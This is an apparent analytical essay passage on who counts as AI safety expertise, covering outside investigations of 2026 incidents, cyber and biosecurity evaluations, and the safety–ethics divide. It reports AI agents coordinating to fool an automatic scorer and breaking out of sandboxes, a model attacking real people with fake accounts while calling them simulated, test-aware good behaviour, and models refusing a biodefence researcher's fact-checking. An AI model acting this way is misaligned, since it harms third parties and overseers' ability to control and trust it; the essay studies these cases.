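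### METR's six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR said, according to The Decoder, that independent investigators of such an incident would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate, but on a much smaller scale.

Two METR staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at the company. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

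OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outsiders had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not vouch for it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names the security firm CrowdStrike as one of the advisers OpenAI engaged to validate key findings.

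OpenAI chose the period that the outside investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and their investigation covered seven agreed questions. It excluded the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, as Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary. METR could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down and closed it even to its own researchers.

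METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It needed the models because nobody could have read more than a thousand enormous transcripts in the time available. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run the other 5 percent of the agents, did most of the reading. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

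OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says that this removed nothing important to its conclusions. In a footnote, the investigators write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their findings. The disclosure was honest, but a financial auditor would struggle to keep investors' confidence after publishing a similar one.

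In OpenAI's favour, it invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data, and the number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300. The findings were also unflattering to OpenAI. Its terms seem to have limited the questions investigators could ask more than they softened the findings.

METR later got better terms from Anthropic, whose models had broken into real systems during four sets of cyber tests. Anthropic describes the agreement in its account of those incidents.

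| | What METR wanted | What OpenAI gave | What Anthropic agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| **Transcripts** | Complete records of the relevant incidents | About 1,300, nearly all from one week | Records from outside the period of the incidents as well |
| **Staff** | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |

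The agreement with Anthropic led to the discovery of a fourth incident before METR had investigated anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and they found the fourth incident among those.

### The incident in AISI's own testing

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a routine cyber test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

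AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did in cyber tests at the time but no longer does. AISI therefore exposed the public to some of the dangerous behaviour it exists to find before it reaches them.

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. AISI had a reason to blame the model and Anthropic had a reason to blame the test, but each acknowledged problems on its own side. AISI had already acknowledged that its testing conditions were permissive. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged its model to have shown severe overreach and dishonesty. Still, both accounts came from organisations involved in the incident. Anthropic, which wrote *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), built the model, and AISI ran the test. Four of the six people who wrote AISI's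 technical report had also written *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), on the institute's methods for testing how models behave.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation, and this was the hardest part of the incident to interpret. If the model believed it, the incident looks more like a mistake than bad conduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the exercise in simulated form for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model gave invalid reasons for this conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model says it thinks nothing is real.

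Anthropic had reached a similar view of its own four incidents. It had first described three of them as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. A developer and a government evaluator therefore reached much the same rule for weighing a common kind of evidence, which is how notions of validity in Haas's sense might develop.

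XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed on whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because of their awareness that they were being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse outside one. In Anthropic's simulation of a similar incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, but Anthropic was unsure how far those figures apply to the real world.

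### AISI's test and OpenAI's risk rating

In the third case the evaluator was checking OpenAI's rating of its own product, against thresholds that OpenAI wrote. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber risk if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first said only that it could not rule this out for GPT-6 Astra. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it rated that model Critical.

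AISI had tested a pre-release copy from 10 to 13 November. Its test, Zero Energy, is an imitation company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives further details.

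| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Until then, the public had only OpenAI's own claim to rely on. The test was limited because nobody was defending the network, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's conclusion also covers only whether the models fit OpenAI's definition of Critical, not whether the threshold is in the right place or what a company should do once a model crosses it.

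Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". However, AISI then saw the same model defeat a hardened network in every completed run.

Both organisations may be right, because they probably meant different things by "hardened" and may have allowed different amounts of time and computing. The time limit alone could have reversed AISI's result, since GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half of its runs if AISI had stopped each one after a day. AISI and Irregular had found in earlier joint work that small budgets understate what recent models can do. But OpenAI's definition depends on the word "hardened", so an official who read only Irregular's assessment might reasonably have thought that GPT-6 Astra fell short of Critical.

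### How far evaluation has become a profession

Accountants and doctors have common standards, required training, codes of conduct and licences, and people can sue them for bad work. Evaluators have little of this so far.

| Mark of a profession | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shared standards | Voluntary and incomplete |
| Training | No required qualification |
| Code of conduct | None that binds the whole field |
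| Licensing | None, but developers decide whom to admit |
| Liability | Unsettled |

Standards have made the most progress. The government institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July to continue developing best practice. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of independent testing organisations, published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. AISI provides its testing software, Inspect, for free, and in June it released parts of the other tools behind its evaluations. Evaluators who ignore these standards and tools may lose some respect, but they are still allowed to practise.

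People learn the work on the job or through fellowships. Organisations mostly set their own rules of conduct, such as METR's policy of not taking payment from a developer for an independent assessment.

The closest thing to a licence for outside evaluators comes from the companies whose models they test. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests built by one outside partner, whose misconfigured environment left Claude connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was part of the response, and outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run its pre-release models without cyber safeguards. This is a reasonable precaution, but it lets a company decide who may test its products, and a company could use a security rule as an excuse to exclude a critic.

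The Record reports that the summer's incidents raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. If Mythos 5 had done serious damage during AISI's test, the victim could have blamed the institute that left the internet connected or the company that trained the model. Evaluators might also be at fault for passing a model that later does harm. Negligence would be hard to prove while the field has no agreed standard of competent work.

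### Auditors by the end of December

The US government has meanwhile created sudden demand for outside auditors. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before knowing the minimum those auditors should check.

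Auditing a developer's controls is different from testing its models. An auditor might check that the right people reviewed a model before staff began using it, or that somebody could stop a training run in an emergency. An accounting or security firm could do much of this. Such a firm would be less able to judge whether the model would attack a stranger's software project, and the people who can judge that are already busy.

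Payment also creates a conflict of interest, because a company normally pays the auditor it hires. METR's policy rules out such payment for its independent assessments. Financial auditors have long had the same conflict, but they can lose their licences and must follow accounting standards. The first AI auditors will lack most of these protections.

### Whether shared tests create shared standards of evidence

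Evaluators are arguably the part of the field that comes closest to shared notions of validity. The ozone scientists met in 1987 to compare their models' projections. AISI and CAISI have gone further by jointly testing Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and several countries' institutes have run joint exercises on AI agents. Two people who disagree completely about human extinction can still agree that a model solved Zero Energy in 12 out of 12 runs. The alignment researchers McLean interviewed had no comparable way to settle their arguments about deception.

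Testing works much better for abilities than for behaviour. A model that breaks into a network is able to do so under those conditions, whatever it was thinking. But when a model refrains from attacking a stranger, nobody yet knows how to tell whether it did so out of good character or because it suspected it was being watched.

Evaluators can also agree about tests without agreeing about anything else. An engineer at CAISI could measure hacking ability for national security reasons and think that talk of AI takeover is silly. In Haas's scheme, people who share causal beliefs and a body of knowledge but not values form a discipline or a profession, so evaluators as a whole are at most that. METR's staff would fit his definition of an epistemic community more easily, since METR looks for catastrophic risks and campaigns for independent investigations.

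Critics can point out that people often move between evaluating and developing models. AISI recruited leaders from DeepMind in its first months, though its present chief executive, Henry de Zoete, came from Oxford's governance initiative. Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope for a job at Anthropic applies to anyone who could earn the most by later working for the company they are testing. But a person who has never worked on a frontier model may not know where to look for problems. Requiring people to declare their interests, and to wait before moving between the two roles, would address some of these conflicts of interest without excluding those with experience.

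The more serious objection is that evaluators measure what is convenient to measure, and shared tests may give everyone the same blind spots. It is easy, for example, to score whether a model finds data hidden on an imitation network. Anthropic had tested its models extensively before release, but never with a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Its testing did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave in one. Anthropic added such a test after the incidents. AISI also built a new test, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

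Good tests are also slow to build. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and de Zoete said the institute had expected it to last much longer. The two Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it.

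## Biosecurity, cybersecurity and nuclear specialists

AISI's staff watched GPT-6.2 Astra break into an imitation company network, but the test didn't show them how badly a similar attack would hurt a real hospital or power grid. People who run and defend such systems can say more about that. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, told ChinaTalk that a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine's grid cut power to a couple of hundred thousand people for only about four hours, because the operators switched to manual control. An AI researcher who had never worked with power stations might not know that operators could do this.

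Domain specialists know what an attacker with a good AI would still lack, which defences exist, and how much harm would follow if those defences failed. Many of them know little about machine learning, and for these questions they seldom need to. They contribute to the assessment of AI risks in five ways:

- They write tests, because someone has to know which problems really stop people.
- They take the tests themselves, which gives a human score to compare with the model's.
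- They red-team models, which means trying to get dangerous help out of them as an attacker would.
- They help companies judge when a model has become dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards.
- They advise governments. Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a meeting in Washington where AI and biosecurity experts compared how they assess risk, with staff from two congressional offices present.

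The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks AI has made specialist skill less of a barrier to doing harm. Any doctor could poison someone, he writes in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), but years of medical training also teach a code of ethics, and AI gives people the ability without the training. He doubts that companies' safeguards will help for long, because people will share open models that have none. If he is right, the risk depends heavily on how much of a specialist's skill a model can supply.

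### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, tried to measure this for virology. Ordinary exams test facts, but much of a virologist's skill lies in working out why an experiment failed, often from a photograph, and people mostly learn this from colleagues. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how SecureBio turned such knowledge into the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

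Its staff recruited virologists by email and at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting. Recruits needed at least one year of graduate research and had nearly six years on average. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions in total, drawn from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio dropped questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web and left out material it judged too hazardous, which left 322 questions.

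As the human baseline, virologists answered sets of questions matched to their stated areas of expertise and averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3, then the leading model, scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and beat 94 percent of the virologists on their own sets. Gemini 1.5 Pro had already passed the median virologist when Google released it in February 2024.

The experts scored only 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, but the marking was strict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that each question listed between four and ten statements, and only someone who picked out exactly the true ones got the mark. Guessing would succeed at most about once in sixteen tries. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question and could not consult colleagues, which virologists normally do when they are stuck.

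The official answers were only what a few virologists had agreed on. SecureBio thinks the models did well because their training data contained so much expert discussion that they could identify the consensus better than most individuals. In a few cases, several models consistently gave a different answer from the official one. Once a model is better than the people who wrote the answers, it is hard to tell whether the model or the official answer is wrong.

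Developers still use the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers the text-only questions from the current 279-question version, along with a newer test on human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected.

### Forecasts of a man-made epidemic

A high score matters for safety only if the ability it measures makes a disaster more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, which the institute ran between December 2024 and February 2025. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios about what AI could do, and with various safeguards in place.

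| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last row shows what biosecurity experts can add. Companies that make DNA to order can check who their customers are and what they are ordering, and this defence works whichever AI model an attacker used.

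Most participants thought AI would not match the best team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested o3 and found that it had matched the best team by April 2025, a couple of months after the survey closed.

The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories, think-tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. More than three-quarters had doctorates, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. But the institute had invited about 1,500 people and warned them that the survey could take 5 to 15 hours. People willing to spend that long on it probably consider the subject more important than the average virologist does.

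### What happened in the laboratory

Two trials with novices, published in February 2026, had very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI group also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

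In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a real laboratory attempting five tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. The novices received almost no instructions, and about half could use leading AI models with some safeguards removed. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

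With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about those available at the end of 2026.

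*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out.

| | Novices completing the main tasks, internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
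| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This weakens the case for relying on virologists to judge what a would-be attacker lacks. The people with the most laboratory experience made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The sample included only seventeen virologists, though, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

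The first panel of specialists underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests, and a later panel overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. The second panel put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent, then lowered it to 0.2 percent after learning the results. Yet AI had already passed the VCT threshold that the first panel had said would raise the risk to 1.5 percent. The panels had different members and defined a disaster slightly differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that a company should be careful about basing a safety threshold on what experts say they would believe if AI passed some future test.

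Much of the remaining disagreement is about *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people learn by working beside someone who already has it. Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, and argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that AI risk assessments leave it out. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* adds that a weapons programme has to coordinate many stages of work, so help with one stage may not get it far. Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the barrier is getting lower. One piece of evidence in the interview is that AI-designed viruses, which infect only bacteria, worked in the laboratory.

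The bacterial viruses show that AI can design something new, but trained scientists grew them. The laboratory trial addresses the question about novices more directly, and somebody needs to repeat it with current models.

### Nuclear results that outsiders cannot check

Virologists can at least argue about a test in public. Nuclear weapons specialists often can't, because the correct answers are classified.

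In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The agency's specialists red-teamed Claude in a top-secret computing environment to see whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Private companies can't do this properly themselves because they don't have the secrets they would be testing for. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could share, which Anthropic used to build a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests and was already running on conversations with Claude.

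The classifier cannot easily distinguish a student asking about reactors from someone planning a bomb, because both may use many of the same words. The right people to draw up the list are those who know which questions a bomb-maker would need to ask.

However, the public can't tell how thorough the red-teaming was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, told *Wired* in October 2025 that a reassuring result might mean only that the model had never seen sensitive nuclear material in training. In that case, the result would be little evidence of how good the agency's questions were. The agency could answer this objection only by describing the questions, which it presumably can't do. A second team with security clearance, perhaps from an allied country, could repeat the tests and announce whether it agreed. The public would still have to trust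 the two governments, but that is better than trusting one government and the company.

### The dispute between security and AI safety

Security professionals can speak much more freely, and in 2026 many of them criticised AI safety researchers. Booth reported in TIME that the two communities were clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe (*AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, 2026).

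The quarrel grew out of incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that many security professionals blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment. These researchers expected the problem to get worse as agents learned to hide their reasoning.

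Saxe, who has worked in both fields, supports much of the security professionals' account. OpenAI's agents were in a poor sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Nobody seems to have been monitoring them, although monitoring was standard practice. He blames the pressure to release models quickly, which left companies protecting huge training runs with the security habits of a graduate student's computer lab. On this view, people who worry about the motives of future machines have overlooked a badly secured network.

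Rob T. Lee, a digital forensics specialist, made a related complaint after Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra briefed US senators on the dangers of AI in September 2026. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) objected that nobody in the room came from cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. The objection was fair, although Cotra had just helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Lee also doubted that people who talk of a 10 percent chance of extinction really believe it, since none of them seem to be cashing in their pensions. That argument is weaker, because someone with a 90 percent chance of surviving the decade still has reason to keep a pension.

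Safety researchers can reply that the security account explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. An ordinary program doesn't look for a way around its restrictions. A better sandbox would not have made Mythos 5 less willing to attack real people. A sandbox also can't be sealed completely if the agents are to be useful. Saxe points out that OpenAI's agents escaped partly because they could download software packages, as programmers do every day.

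The people who know both fields disagree much less. Kapoor and Narayanan side with the security professionals on what went wrong in July, and think extra money would do more good in control research than in alignment. But they don't think methods from the 1990s will be enough to contain more capable agents, and they admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Saxe wants better sandboxes, better monitoring and better-aligned models, and says companies have yet to use much of the existing research on all three. The security professionals seem right about the incidents of 2026, but their account is less convincing as a forecast, since the precautions that would have stopped those agents may not stop later ones.

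Who decides is a harder question. According to Saxe, the US government temporarily held back Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because they were too good at finding weaknesses in software. He thinks officials looked at the wrong evidence, since defenders had used AI to fix tens of thousands of bugs while attackers still relied mostly on tricking people and exploiting known weaknesses. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), Saxe argues that companies should make their strongest cyber models widely available and watch for abuse.

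A test of ability can't settle this, because the effect of releasing a model depends on who uses it and how quickly. Saxe is well qualified to judge that, though he has also co-founded a security company. But evidence about what attackers are doing now can quickly go out of date, and Schneier quotes a warning from the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years". Saxe says that no part of the US government collects the evidence he would have used. He wants to set up an organisation to collect it, but the officials who held the models back had no such organisation to consult.

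*Be a good AI ancestor* (Lisa Thee, Help Net Security, 2026) recommends a method that both sides could probably accept. Companies would define what an AI must never do, test whether it does any of those things, and prove that they comply. Security firms have long worked this way, but people would first have to agree on what to prohibit.

### How cryptographers judged an AI result

Cryptographers had agreed on most of this before AI arrived. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results about lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems seem very hard even for quantum computers, and cryptographers have built new encryption standards on them. Three of the papers supported the security of certain lattice systems. The fourth described a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves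 some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than the exponential time that makes an encryption system safe.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* the same month, so its members had either seen the papers early or worked very fast. They found the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging keys and signing documents. They expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards anyway. On 3 December NIST, the agency that publishes the standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

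Software had already checked the proofs, so nobody had to take Anthropic's word for the mathematics. Only cryptographers, however, could judge well whether a true theorem about certain lattices threatened the systems people use. They could do so quickly because the standards are public and researchers have spent decades agreeing on what counts as breaking one. They also did not need to run Claude or interview Anthropic's staff, so they avoided the access problems METR had at OpenAI.

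AI safety cannot simply copy this. No theorem would prove that a model is safe to release, and models could imitate a public standard for good behaviour during tests. But such a panel could probably judge some narrower claims, such as whether a monitoring device leaks secrets.

### Whether these specialists belong to the field

The cryptographers contributed a result to AI safety by judging a claim about their own subject, which required no opinion about AI takeover. Most of the virologists who wrote questions for SecureBio probably did much the same. When SecureBio asked some of them whether they used language models in their work, all of those asked said no. *Artificial Intelligence and Virology*, a commentary by Traverse, Ozonoff and colleagues on the American Society for Virology's website, is mainly about what AI can do for virologists, and describes it as useful for speeding up certain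 kinds of analysis.

Other biosecurity specialists have joined the field. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, works at METR. The trial's other senior author, Joe Torres, appears in the acknowledgements of *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, alongside several biosecurity researchers and staff of the centre. These people share a policy aim with governance scholars and evaluators, and at least some beliefs about how AI could lead to an epidemic. They could therefore belong to the same epistemic community under Haas's criteria, which would exclude a virologist who only spent a few afternoons writing questions.

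Specialists who join the AI safety field can explain their own field to AI researchers and stay long enough to improve the tests. Those who only contribute a result are more useful as a check, because they have less reason to want a particular answer. Agreement with AI safety researchers is weaker evidence when it comes from biosecurity experts who attend AI safety workshops than when it comes from a virologist who has never been to one.

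Specialists who want to check the research can also find that AI models refuse to help. Stephen Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about fifteen years, spent the past year reviewing how far test scores can predict real danger. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), he describes asking a group of AI agents to check his facts. Nearly every model he tried refused because the subject was biosecurity, so he had to do the checking himself.

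## AI ethics and fairness researchers

Many AI ethics and fairness researchers think that people who talk about AI safety worry about the wrong things, and the two groups have argued about this for years. The two main conferences on AI ethics and fairness, AIES and FAccT, both began in 2018.

### Reasons to count them

These researchers study harm from AI and have developed ways to find it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about lighter-skinned men less than 1 percent of the time, but the worst of them misclassified about 35 percent of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru could run these tests as ordinary users, whereas METR had to negotiate access with OpenAI.

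People with experience measuring bias would be useful to the AI companies now looking for outside auditors. They would not know from that experience how to test whether a model might attack someone's server, but few other auditors know how to do that either.

Ethics researchers can also claim some influence on early policy, though the evidence is weaker. Roytburg and Miller point to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which they call influential. They think it gives robust guidance on fairness but few technical solutions, and it does not address long-term catastrophes. Haas would want to know which researchers persuaded which officials, which the document's existence cannot show.

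Leaving these researchers out may also benefit AI developers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that if "AI safety" refers only to future catastrophes, developers can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation, a practice critics call safety-washing.

### Reasons to leave them out

If a company's hiring software keeps rejecting women, a safety researcher might say that the designers gave the software the wrong goal, such as imitating past hiring decisions. An ethics researcher would be more likely to ask why those decisions disadvantaged women, who chose to automate them, and whether a rejected applicant could appeal.

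Roytburg and Miller similarly argue that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. Safety researchers therefore look mainly for technical solutions, while ethics researchers want regulation, stronger institutions and a say in design for the people affected.

These are different causal beliefs in Haas's sense, and they lead to different policies. The two groups often have different values as well. Someone who most wants justice for people already harmed and someone who most wants to prevent human extinction could agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about how to spend a research budget.

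Some engineers also complain that calls for justice or inclusion seldom specify what a programmer should change. This may be true of many papers, but it is a poor reason to exclude the people who wrote them, since a draft treaty doesn't specify that either.

Some people don't fit this contrast well. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe two overlapping communities with a good deal of goodwill between them, and think the usual picture of two camps is largely false. The first International AI Safety Report, which Roytburg and Miller accuse of largely neglecting bias and fairness, has a section on bias. Its authors include Deborah Raji, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Alondra Nelson, all known for work on the harms of existing systems.

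### People who refuse the name

Some people an analyst might count as AI safety experts would object. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a well-known critic of AI companies, has called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Emily Bender, who studies the dangers of large language models, identifies as a linguist and not as an AI researcher, according to TIME. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the term "AI" itself, arguing that it does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. Much of Bender's work would still count as AI safety research under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition.

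Technical researchers can be just as reluctant. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a newsletter post by someone who also works in the field, quotes one of them as saying, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The post suggests that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. If the names change meaning this quickly, a survey that asked people whether they were AI safety researchers would partly measure which name was in fashion.

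The argument between the two groups has lasted longer than their names. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) compares it to the ouroboros, the mythical snake that eats its own tail.

### Who writes papers with whom

In December 2025 Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide with a co-authorship network, which links any two researchers who have written a paper together. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences. Nine were general machine learning or language-processing venues, and the other three were AIES, FAccT and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

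Roytburg and Miller chose 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. In a trial on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the safety keywords matched 41 percent of the papers that were not about safety, and the ethics keywords matched 56 percent of those that were not about ethics. They therefore had a language model check each paper's title and abstract, which reduced the total to 6,442. Two human annotators reviewed a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with more than 90 percent of them.

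Each paper then got a score:

safety score = safety keywords matched ÷ all safety and ethics keywords matched

Roytburg and Miller classed a paper as pure safety if it scored 1, pure ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored anything in between. They labelled authors the same way, by combining the scores of each author's papers.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Papers** | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
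| **All authors** | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |
| **Authors with at least two papers** | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

The network covered the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Its homophily, the share of ties that join people of the same group, was 83.1 percent. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship ties connected 16.9 percent of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random among the authors and kept the ties unchanged, the figure was 21.5 percent. They concluded that institutions and social ties separate the two fields more than ideas do.

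### Testing the result

The homophily figure of 83.1 percent cannot mean that more than four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, though Roytburg and Miller interpret it that way. About 51 percent of authors in the network are mixed, so many of the ties must involve them. Under the study's definitions, a safety-only author also cannot have written a paper with an ethics-only author, because the shared paper would have made at least one of them mixed. If the labels were strict, no tie would cross the divide, but the figure implies that about 17 percent do.

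The study's calculation almost certainly assigned each mixed author to either safety or ethics, because the reported 83.1 percent can be reproduced from those two groups alone. Homophily was 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors. For every tie between the groups, that gives 0.735 ÷ 0.265 = 2.77 ties within safety and 0.682 ÷ 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The share of ties within either group is then 4.91 ÷ 5.91, or 83.1 percent. This figure therefore describes people who lean towards safety or ethics, many of whom have published on both.

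The figure is still well above the 50 percent or so expected if people ignored these leanings when choosing co-authors. Network scientists use a measure called modularity to make this kind of comparison with chance. But some of the excess is automatic, because two co-authors share at least one paper, and that paper helps determine both their labels. They would often end up on the same side even if neither cared about the divide. Shuffling the labels among authors removes this effect, so it underestimates the figure expected by chance. It would have been fairer to shuffle the labels among papers and then recalculate the authors' labels.

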